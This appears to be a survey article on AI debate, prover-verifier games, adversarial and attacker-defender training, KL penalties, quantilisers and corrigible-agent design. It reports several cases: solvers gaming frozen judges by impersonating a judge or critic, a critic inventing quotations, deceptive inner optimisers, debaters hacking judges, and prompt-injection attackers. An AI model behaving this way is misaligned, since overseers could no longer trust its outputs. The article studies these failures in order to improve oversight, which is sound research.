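In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a discriminator to train small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat. In a toy version, the imitator could produce only a single bell curve, but the data had several peaks. Likelihood training spread the curve over all possible outputs, while adversarial training concentrated it on a part the imitator could reproduce. Ye and colleagues see this as an advantage for a small model that cannot copy everything.

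In Ye and colleagues' experiments with real language models, the imitator began to exploit a frozen discriminator after about 300 steps by writing extremely long answers. They saw no such exploitation over thousands of steps when the discriminator kept training. With GPT-4o as the judge, their largest imitator scored 52.1, slightly above the 51.7 of GPT-5-Chat, the model it was imitating. A perfect copy should score the same, so the excess is either noise or a difference that the discriminator did not detect.

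A discriminator that keeps training can also forget faults it learned to detect earlier. If an imitator switches from inventing facts to refusing questions, the discriminator stops receiving examples of invented facts and may no longer penalise them. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) drew half of each discriminator batch from earlier comparisons. This improved results by 1 to 2 percentage points and reduced the number of times the discriminator did worse than chance from six to one.

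### Is it safe to imitate people?

People have limited abilities and usually stop when a job is done, so a good copy of a person might do the same. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and then let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation of a human and easy to tell from one. An advanced imitator will probably imitate better than that.

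One objection is that nobody has data on how a person would behave with the power to dominate everyone else, so an imitator with that power would have no example to follow. This matters less if copying people is unlikely to give an AI such power.

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worries about small errors in imitation. A flexible model that imitates human decisions should learn something like the planning behind them, but probably not an exact copy. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the model learns to plan without that limit. Krueger is unsure how serious the problem is, since many errors may be harmless and developers could restrict the kinds of model that training can produce.

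Cohen and Hutter reply that no human has ever planned so thoroughly as to take over the world just to be sure of succeeding. Even very careful human work is easy to distinguish from such a plan, so an advanced learner should notice the difference. This is a good answer to errors that show up in the training data, but it is weaker if the data contain only short tasks, where planners with and without a time limit might act alike.

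The imitator might also contain an optimiser with its own goal. Predicting people well may require decisions about what to pay attention to, and the part of the imitator that makes those decisions might seek more resources to do so. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part would have no reason to model its choices as affecting anything outside the calculation, because those choices would never have visibly affected the outside world before the calculation ended, and a model of the calculation alone would be simpler.

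In a more worrying version, the inner optimiser imitates people during training so that training does not change it, then pursues its own goal once people start using the system. Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility for other kinds of training in 2019. Cohen and Hutter reply that such an imitator would still need a part that works out what a human would do, and that during training the optimiser would only have to approve that part's answer every time. A component that always outputs "yes" could do the same job, so training should tend to replace the optimiser or put its parameters to better use. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built, especially on whether the two parts share parameters.

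Their argument covers systems that learn directly to predict human actions. The language models that Ye and colleagues trained against a discriminator learned by reinforcement, so they were rewarded for anything the discriminator accepted, whether or not it was human-like. Most current chatbots are not pure imitators either. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement-learning agents that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive base model. The argument that imitation is safe applies to the base model, but much less clearly to the finished system.

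## Can contests between AI systems be used to check them?

A person reviewing a long computer program can easily miss a fault that an AI critic would find. Some researchers therefore set AI systems against each other. They want each side to get better at beating the other, because a stronger critic should catch more of what people overlook.

Such checks are most needed where people cannot judge the result themselves. Someone who can't do a backflip can still see whether a robot has done one, but may have no idea whether a thousand-page proof is correct or whether an alleged flaw in it is real.

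### The rules of debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game for such cases in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems, here called Alice and Bob, play it before a human judge.

1. Both see a question and state an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
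4. The winner gains what the loser loses.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali, which sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line of argument, so the judge doesn't have to weigh every merit of both places. After training, developers can use the opening answer without running the debate.

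The scheme rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this holds, and they ran a small one with handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole digit, and one argued for the right answer while the other argued for a wrong one. The judge, a neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. The judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater did not have to commit to one false digit in advance. The test also favoured the honest debater because a debater could choose a misleading pixel but could not invent one.

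### What the complexity result assumes

Irving and colleagues also compared debate with complexity classes, which group problems by difficulty. A judge with limited time can solve only fairly easy problems alone. With one adviser, the judge can also settle problems whose answers are quick to check, a class called NP. With two debaters, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

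Counting primes shows how a contest between two AI systems can expose a false claim. Suppose one system, Alice, claims that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The two figures have to add up to 169, so at least one is wrong, and the other system, Bob, picks a half with a wrong figure. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after about ten halvings they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Doubling the range adds only one more round.

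The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge follows a quick procedure without mistakes. Training may fall well short of perfect play. The theorem shows that a suitable judge exists for each problem, but it does not show that people are suitable judges. People often reject a sound argument because they already believe the opposite. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy.

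### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half is wrong. Suppose instead that Alice claims a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says none contains a factor. Bob can find out with a quick test that she is wrong, but to identify a range that contains a factor, he would have to find one, and nobody knows a fast way to do that with an ordinary computer. He can only guess, so he usually loses. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also arose in an early experiment on debate.

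*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates that an honest side can win with a moderate amount of computation, even if the dishonest side uses vastly more. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. For a large program, they would have to explain every piece of code.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid that problem by changing Bob's role. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on the chosen part until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. Alice earns a reward only if she named the right direction, and its size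 depends on how far off Bob was.

Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten ranges contains a factor and neither side knows which. Bob gives each range a 90% chance of containing no factors. Whichever range Alice picks probably contains none, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that range into ten again, his new estimate is off by about 1 point. Bob therefore no longer loses for failing to find the flaw.

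Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can beat any estimator in this game, however powerful, if it can answer all its own subclaims and its argument is *stable*. They also proved that, against a dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward low with not much more computation than the prover uses, even if the argument is unstable.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cannot add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. The number ρ measures this. If each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works. Two flawed studies among the eight would remove the majority. If each of the eight has a one-in-four chance of being flawed, then in the worst case two are always flawed and the majority is always lost, so ρ is 4. For a chain of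 ten steps that must all be right, ρ is 10.

The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where *d* is the number of times the debate splits a claim. With three splits, this is 1/256 for the drug argument and 1/10,000 for the chain, so the training signal would be very faint. The bound on the estimator's work also grows as 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of parts in each split, so ten parts multiply it by about a billion. The game also rejects a true argument if the prover cannot find a stable way to make it, which errs on the side of safety but makes the method less useful.

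An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three of the researchers found it, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

A sound theorem would still be only part of an argument that a particular AI system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists four things developers would have to show: that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that its setting can tolerate some errors.

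### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Another approach is to train a model to write solutions that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became so convoluted that people with 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately.

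They then gave the model, called the prover, two roles. It earned reward for convincing a much smaller verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role. Each round began with a new verifier, which learned from the solutions of earlier provers.

Sneaky provers needed more and more training to fool successive verifiers. Some attacks on a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power kept working until late in the experiment. A verifier ten times larger resisted every attack after the first round, at least for the 8,000 steps the researchers allowed. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness, a shortfall Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

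Training became unstable when the verifier was made much smaller, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes. The method also needed known correct answers, which developers would not have for the questions where they most need help.

### Experiments with debaters and critics

Early tests of debate used people in every role. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023), judges answered questions about stories they could read only in short excerpts that the debaters picked. After months of practice, the judges were right about 84% of the time, some 10 points better than when they heard from one adviser who argued for an assigned answer. They were still confidently wrong on 6–7% of questions.

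Part of that gain may have come from the excerpts, since debate helps less when judges can read the whole text. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) therefore gave AI judges the full problem and the proposed answer. A critic from a stronger model raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of repeating them. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable improvement. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on a critic.

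*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found a similar split in October 2026. It reports that debate helped human judges, while its effect on AI judges varied. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85% to 79%. Both changes were close to the borderline of statistical significance.

None of these tests trained the debaters against a judge for long, and a judge's errors usually begin to matter after long training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer training experiment at Google DeepMind, in which a Gemini model worked on hard maths problems with a weaker, frozen model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the Gemini model's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted its answer. In the debate version,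 the Gemini model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of votes that rejected the answer.

| What the solver trained on | Peak accuracy | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell as the solver exploited the judge |
| The judge, after hearing a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held for many more steps |
| The correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

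Without a critic, the solver began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and it did so in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. This behaviour did not appear when a critic was present. The gain in peak accuracy is small. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that the gain lasted, because developers who lack the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

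Training did not make the critic honest. In one version, the researchers instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward came only from rejections, and by the end of training it rarely conceded. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers limited its criticisms to 150 words or fewer. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the weaker judge, although it had brought no benefit with the normal one.

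Kenton and colleagues think that debate training teaches the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections. Debate did help in the DeepMind experiment, but it needed careful balancing, and the experiment used maths problems, which have definite answers. A judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one in ethics or policy.

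### Training attackers and defenders together

Developers also use contests to make language models resist misuse. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request, and the defender answers it. A separate classifier rewards the defender for harmless answers, for refusing harmful requests and for helping with innocent ones. The attacker's main reward is the exact opposite of the defender's. Without the innocent requests, the defender could win by refusing everything.

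Liu and colleagues proved that at an equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely, according to the classifier. If some prompt drew harmful answers, the attacker would use it, and the defender would do better by refusing. The proof assumes that a plain refusal never scores below zero, and it does not show that training reaches an equilibrium. It also covers only the average score of the possible answers to a prompt, so the defender could still give a harmful answer on rare occasions. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) used a stricter kind of equilibrium in which every answer the defender might give is safe. They also trained separate models for the two roles, because opposite goals pull a shared model's parameters in conflicting directions.

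After Liu and colleagues' co-training, four models improved by an average of 33–45% on standard tests of refusing harmful requests. The training also helped against new attacks. Three attack methods that adapt to their target, none of which the models had trained against, succeeded 31% less often on average. It helped least against attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, which succeeded 76–88% of the time before the training and still succeeded 62–80% of the time afterwards.

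Co-training also kept the attacks varied. An attacker that trained against a frozen defender used one tactic 86% of the time, but when both sides trained, the attacker used no tactic more than 30% of the time. This may depend on the method. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and Minnich (2026) found that their attackers tended to lose variety. Their defenders became safer without losing much general usefulness.

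OpenAI has applied the idea on a far larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against a varied population of defenders, using about as much computing power as some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs. The attacker specialises in prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. It broke every earlier model in the GPT-5 series and, in one test, found more working attacks than human experts. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues hope for a "flywheel" in which stronger attackers and more robust defenders train each other, but they say that robustness remains "far from solved".

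An attacker that has to produce a working input cannot trigger some failures. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of a particular 617-digit number. Nobody can factor that number today, so no attacker could trigger the bad behaviour in training, but someone might publish the factors later. Under relaxed adversarial training, the attacker only has to describe such a situation, for example "an input that contains the factors". An overseer estimates how likely the situation is and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably in it, and training penalises the model accordingly. The overseer would have to understand the model's inner workings well enough to make these estimates without testing the model on such an input. Hubinger's overseer is a strengthened version of the model, so the scheme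 also needs a way to stop a deceptive model from corrupting its own overseer.

### What limits each contest

Most of these schemes have bounded payoffs, since a debater can do no better than win the debate. But nearly all of them are "unbounded" in the sense that the AI systems' abilities escalate, which their designers want. Irving and colleagues, for example, hope that debaters will end up about as strong as AI systems trained without any safety measures.

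| Scheme | How it could be unbounded | What bounds it |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Escalating ability | Limits on turns and words; a winner-takes-all payoff |
| Prover-estimator debate | Escalating ability, as the estimator needs more computation than the prover | A fixed number of rounds; few parts in each split |
| Prover-verifier training | Unbounded payoff, as the verifier's scores have no maximum | A penalty that pulls the scores towards zero; known answers; a set number of rounds |
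| Attacker against defender | Escalating ability; open-ended means if the attacker has tools | Rules on what the attacker may change; no reward for breaking them |
| Relaxed adversarial training | No resting point, if the attacker can always describe a new situation | A level of risk that the overseer accepts |

Zero-sum scoring keeps the total reward constant, so debaters gain nothing by colluding to please the judge. It does not limit their skill, as AlphaZero's self-play showed. A frozen judge cannot drift along with the debaters, but its errors also stay fixed, so the debaters can find them. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, matches against opponents from earlier and later in training showed that both sides had mostly stopped improving after about 40% of training, with no clear sign of cycling. Kenton and colleagues do not know why accuracy levelled off below what the correct answers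 made possible.

### Debaters that aim to win

Limiting the number of turns in a debate does not constrain a debater that can act outside it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that debaters that plan ahead to win would probably think of hacking the judge or their opponent. He thought debaters that do not plan this way would be too weak to make a decisive difference to AI safety. He later called this a false choice, because an AI could try to win while keeping to the spirit of the rules.

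He still thinks the destructive case is more likely than not. The debater is rewarded for some aspect of winning but not for leaving the rest of the world alone, so he expects it to seek power whenever that helps it win.

Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the DeepMind experiment, disagreed that capable systems must plan so broadly. He argued that people achieve a great deal without considering every possible way to reach their goals, and that an AI might likewise improve by searching more skilfully among ordinary arguments, without considering hacking. Another commenter replied that a system strong enough to matter would have to search harder than any person does, and that such a search is itself the danger. Shah did not present his view as a safety plan. He put the chance of disaster in his own scenario at perhaps 30%, and found 50% plausible.

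The DeepMind results support one step in Byrnes's argument, because the critic followed its reward over its instructions. Another result from the same experiment favours debate. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training overrode that instruction too, and the solver went back to solving problems correctly. The experiment could not test whether a stronger debater would act outside the debate, because these players could only write text.

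### AI workers that check each other

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, expects companies to divide work among many AI systems with narrow, measurable goals. One system would write code and be rewarded for leaving few bugs, while another would test the code and be rewarded for each bug it finds. A proposal would come with a claim that managers can check, such as that it makes a website faster, even if nobody understands the code.

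Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, agreed that companies will probably work this way but doubted that it settles the matter. A tester that gains by reporting serious bugs will exaggerate them if it can, so another system must argue that its tests are misleading, and people have to decide between them. He compared this to asking a layperson to settle a dispute between two senior Amazon engineers who care only about looking good today. He argued that laypeople in human organisations rely on trust in experts that has built up over years. He was fairly optimistic that such checks could work for AI systems beyond human level, and would accept a 75% chance that the problem turns out not to matter, but thought 99% hard to defend.

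Barak declined to give probabilities. He conceded that he would not simply train a code writer and a tester against each other in a zero-sum game over the number of bugs, because two systems that train together can drift away from what people want. He preferred fixed goals that people can measure.

Where such goals exist, the evidence favours Barak's view, because Kenton and colleagues' solver did best when it trained on the correct answers. When the judge was too weak to check the maths, their critic invented quotations, which is close to what Christiano feared the tester would do.

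## How can the optimising power of each side be limited?

Kenton and colleagues limited their critic to 150 words, but this did not limit its skill at misleading the judge. Designers can also limit an opponent's search, its permitted moves, or how far training can move it from a trusted model. These limits are similarly incomplete, and most of them reduce performance somewhat.

### A fixed number of steps and a fixed set of moves

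Image classifiers give the clearest case. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained classifiers against an attacker that alters each picture slightly. The aim is to find the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label, L is the classifier's loss and E is the average over all pictures. The attacker chooses the change δ that raises the loss most, but only from a permitted set S. Training then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered picture.

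On CIFAR-10, where each colour value runs from 0 to 255, S allowed every value to change by at most 8. The attacker took seven steps per picture. Each step moved every value up or down by 2, and any value that had moved by more than 8 went back to the limit. Without such a limit the task would be impossible, because an attacker that can change every value by more than half its range can turn any picture into the same grey square.

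Limiting the number of steps seems to have weakened the attacker only slightly. Its gains levelled off quickly, and when Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on a few pictures, it kept ending at similar losses. But an attacker that took a single large step was too weak to be useful, because the classifier learned to handle that attack and had no resistance to one with more steps.

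The trained classifier correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures and 45.8% of those altered by a 20-step attacker. After ordinary training, the same kind of network scored 95.2% on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust classifiers with ordinary ones. On unaltered pictures, the most robust classifier for the same CIFAR-10 limit scores 93.6%, while the best ordinary classifier scores 99.5%. The robust classifier's score falls to 75.28% under a standard set of four attacks. Robust classifiers in this group scored 7.6 points lower on average than ordinary networks of the same or similar design. Robust training also takes several times as much computation, because the attacker runs its steps before every update.

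Adversarial training protects a classifier mostly against changes in S. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports results for an attacker that can change 20 of a picture's 1,024 pixels to any colour. Under this attack, five classifiers trained against small changes to every pixel had only 3–9% accuracy, while two trained against changes to a few pixels had 35% and 58%. The formula explains the difference, because its loss counts only changes in S and so training doesn't reward correct answers on other changes.

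Training against a stronger attack can make a classifier more vulnerable to other kinds of attack. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun et al., 2019) scored classifiers on a scale where 100 roughly matches a classifier trained against the attack in question. Raising the permitted change in training from 8 to 32 increased the score against the kind of attack used in training from 83 to 88, but lowered the average score against six other kinds, including artificial snow, fog and warping, from 42 to 32. An ordinary classifier scored 14, so the training still gave some protection against attacks it had not included.

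The method bounds the attacker, which has a narrow set of moves and a fixed amount of search however good the classifier becomes. But narrowing the attacker's moves also narrows the range of classifier failures it can reveal, and attackers outside the laboratory do not have to stay within S.

### A penalty for drifting from a reference model

It is harder to list the permitted moves of a system that writes text. Developers instead start from a reference model, π₀, and penalise the trained model, π, for moving away from it. Training maximises

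E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, π₀)

where *y* is an answer, r(y) is its reward, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. Written out over all possible answers, this is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The probabilities must add up to 1. The standard way to enforce this, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) follows, is to add a term λ(Σ π(y) − 1) and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

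r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Since β and λ are the same for every answer, log π(y) equals log π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant, and therefore

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

This solution is the only optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves this by rewriting the objective as a constant minus β times the divergence between π and the solution. That divergence is smallest only when the two are identical.

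Suppose the reference model gives a common answer 99 times as often as a rare one, and only the rare answer earns a reward of 1. How often the trained model gives the rare answer then depends almost entirely on the penalty's strength.

| β | Odds of the rare answer multiply by | How often the trained model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

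If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no answer's probability can rise by more than a factor of exp(1/β). This cap depends on the bounds on the reward, because doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β.

The penalty also gives training a resting point when the reward is fixed. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximising reward alone collapses a language model onto a few outputs. With the penalty, the optimum is the result of a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines rewards from an unreliable checker. If the checker's errors favour bad answers strongly enough, training without the penalty ends with only bad answers. Even a tiny penalty prevents complete collapse, but the resting point moves arbitrarily close to collapse as β shrinks.

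A small β can also reduce variety. When the reward only marks answers as valid or invalid, the trained model would ideally produce the reference model's valid answers in their original proportions. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a real network may be unable to represent that distribution, and training then tends to concentrate the model's output on ever fewer of the valid answers.

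The reference model is usually only an imitation of people the developers trust. Cohen and colleagues argue that staying close to an imitator does not guarantee staying close to the people it imitates. In an unprecedented situation, a careful imitator cannot rule out behaviour that those people would never show, so it assigns that behaviour a small probability, which optimising for reward can then multiply.

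The proof applies to an idealised imitator that gives some weight to every computable pattern and more weight to simpler ones. Once something unprecedented happens, some policy can get nearly the highest possible reward while its total divergence from the imitator stays small. The size of that divergence depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the event and the goal. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that are still unprecedented, which happens extraordinarily slowly.

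In one experiment, the language model Mixtral served as both the reference model and the student in a conversation. The trained model played the teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. It had a fixed budget of divergence from the reference model for the whole conversation, either 10 or 20, instead of a penalty. A budget of 10 is enough for the trained model to always produce a pattern that the reference model would produce once in 22,026 conversations.

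The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then often said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Another language model, GPT-3.5, preferred the untrained teacher in 85% of comparisons with the budget of 10 and 89% with the budget of 20. In longer conversations on the same total budget, silence was at least as common, because continuing the pattern used little of the budget once the teacher had started it. A limit on average drift per word would therefore loosen as conversations grew longer.

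The experiment supports only part of the theory, because silence is a mild failure and Mixtral is not the idealised imitator. It does show that a fairly tight budget can allow behaviour that teachers would hardly ever engage in.

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a more cautious reference model. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people gives it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If one of the plausible models is correct, an action the people would never take has zero probability, and no reward can raise it. Requests for help provably become rare over time. But nobody yet knows a practical way to compute such a model, and a system that stays close to human behaviour achieves less than a more capable one could.

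### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantiliser* in 2015. It starts from a trusted distribution over actions, ranks the actions by how likely they are to succeed, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, such as the top 1%.

If an action has probability *p* in the trusted distribution, the quantiliser picks it with probability at most *p*/*q*. At *q* = 1%, a one-in-a-million action therefore has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of being picked. The quantiliser's expected harm is at most 100 times that of an action drawn at random from the trusted distribution.

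Best-of-100 sampling has the same bound, because it can only choose an action that is among the 100 candidates. A 1% quantiliser would pick the earlier trick that scored 10 in 10% of cases, about as often as best-of-100 sampling did.

The bound holds however well the quantiliser ranks actions, so it addresses the problem of escalating ability. In the game where the larger number wins, suppose the trusted distribution contains each number from 1 to 100 equally often. A 1% quantiliser writes 100 and goes no higher, even when this means losing to an opponent that writes a million.

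Taylor and colleagues note that quantilising is the best strategy under the pessimistic assumption that the actions do some unknown harm, which is low on average but otherwise arranged as badly as possible. They see choosing the distribution as the main problem, because a random action from it must be safe, yet a random action from its top 1% must be likely to solve the task.

These requirements conflict on hard tasks. If one action in a million solves the task, a 1% quantiliser succeeds at most once in 10,000 attempts. Succeeding half the time would require a *q* of two in a million, which could make a harmful action 500,000 times as likely. A distribution learned from human behaviour may also give some probability to actions that no person would take, a weakness that Cohen and colleagues found in drift penalties.

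The bound also covers only a single choice. If a quantiliser picks three steps separately, the three factors of 100 multiply to a million. Choosing a complete plan at once avoids this, but a trusted distribution over complete plans is harder to obtain.

### Good enough, and then stop

Quantilisers are one attempt at mild optimisation, which means looking for a good enough solution and then stopping. A simpler attempt is *satisficing*, in which a system accepts any plan that passes a threshold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested this for advanced AI but acknowledged a flaw. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers may be to make as many paper clips as physically possible. That plan would pass, so the system would stop searching and carry it out.

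Satisficing limits the reward for further search but not which acceptable plan the system finds first. Drawing plans at random from a trusted distribution and taking the first acceptable one would help limit that choice. If 5% of the plans are acceptable, the search takes 20 draws on average, and no plan becomes more than 20 times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. The paper-clip plan is then dangerous only if the trusted distribution already produces it fairly often.

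Two players in a contest cannot both reach a threshold of winning 55% of their games against each other, so at least one always has a reason to improve. The threshold has to be a win rate against a fixed opponent instead.

Developers already use rough forms of mild optimisation. They stop training early so that a model does not fit the quirks of its data, and they restrict how far ahead a chess program searches so that people can enjoy playing it. Taylor and colleagues note that many AI systems are mild only because they lack ability, a limit that weakens as systems improve. A general penalty for optimising too hard would need a measure of how hard a system is optimising, and when Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016, the existing candidates had not been tried for this purpose. They proposed testing new ideas in video games with deliberate bugs that only a very clever sequence of moves could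 exploit.

### Bounded rewards with an order of priority

A bounded reward limits how much one goal can outweigh the others. Nayebi uses this fact in a formal design for an AI assistant in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026). The assistant receives separate scores for deferring to people, keeping its off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing its task. It maximises a weighted sum of these scores, in which the task score is bounded and has the smallest weight.

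In the simplest version, the assistant has an action in mind. It can wait for a person's approval, switch itself off, or act at once, which disables the switch. The deference score is +1 for waiting and −1 for the other two.

Suppose the weights are 10 for deference, 6 for truthfulness, 5 for low impact and 1 for the task, whose score lies between −1 and 1. Acting at once loses 20 points for deference. It could gain at most 12 points for truthfulness, 5 for low impact and 2 for the task, or 19 in total. It gains nothing for keeping the switch working, because waiting already keeps it working. So the assistant waits. If the task score could reach 1,000, acting at once could score higher than waiting.

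Nayebi proves that, in a single round, an assistant with suitable weights always waits, tells the truth and leaves its off switch alone. Over many rounds, including cases where the assistant creates copies of itself, the chance of a violation stays bounded if the errors in learning and planning are small. The proof that people also benefit on average assumes that an overseer switches the assistant off whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and that switching it off is not harmful on average.

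The guarantees depend on accurate scores. For a single round with learned scores, the proof assumes that their weighted sum is always close to the true one. This is a demanding assumption, because optimisers exploit the errors of learned judges. Waiting for approval also takes people's time.

Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate the criteria after an attacker has modified it, although an efficient randomised test can check for violations within a fixed number of steps. This is a practical reason to give a component a time limit, since its designers can then check all of its permitted running time.

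A bounded reward limits only the payoff, the first sense of "unbounded". A system can still spend unlimited effort on the last fraction of a bounded score, like the broom that keeps filling its cauldron. Nayebi's impact score discourages effort that changes the world, but none of the five scores directly measures computing time.

### Checks that do not guide the search

A separate checker can look for harm that these limits miss. Yudkowsky's rule that safety answers should not guide the search restricts the checker to answering yes or no, but allows it to be somewhat more powerful than the planner. For example, if the planner considers only tomorrow's deliveries, the checker could evaluate effects over the next year.

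Suppose 1% of a planner's routes are illegal and the checker misses a tenth of those. With the planner and checker kept separate, about 0.1% of the routes that pass are illegal. If the planner instead trains on the checker's answers, it can learn to produce mainly illegal routes that the checker misses, and that share could rise towards 100%.

Simply trying again after each rejection is less dangerous but can still do harm. If 90% of the planner's routes were illegal, nearly half of those that eventually passed would be illegal too. A rejection should therefore stop the process and alert someone, especially if rejections are frequent.

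The drawback is that the firm cannot use the warnings to train a better planner automatically. Engineers can also recreate the connection by hand, by adjusting the planner after every warning until the warnings stop. They are then searching for a planner that passes, and some planners pass because the checker has missed their faults.

### The limits in one system

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) combines several of these limits in a working system. A generator takes a correct step from a maths solution and tries to turn it into an error that a judge will accept. It earns 1 if it succeeds, 0 if the judge catches the error and −1 if the step is still correct. The judge earns 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The generator's output has a maximum length, the judge answers only yes or no, and training penalises both for drifting from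 their starting models.

With these rules, the game provably has an equilibrium, though Juneja and colleagues do not claim that training finds it. After training, the judge helped other models solve problems by checking their steps. The models could attempt each step at most five times, so they had little opportunity to search for the judge's errors. Their accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher than with the best comparable judge.

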